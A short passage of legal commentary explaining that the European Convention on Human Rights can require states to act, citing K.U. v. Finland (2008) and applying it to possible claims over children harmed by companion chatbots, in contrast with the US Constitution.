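The Convention can also require a government to act. In *K.U. v. Finland* (2008), someone posted a sexual advertisement on a dating site in the name of a 12-year-old boy, and Finnish law gave the police no way to make the internet provider identify the person. The court held that Finland had violated the boy's right to private life by failing to protect him. A European family whose child was harmed by a companion chatbot could try a similar claim against a state that had no effective law on the subject. The US Constitution generally doesn't require the government to protect people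 from private companies.
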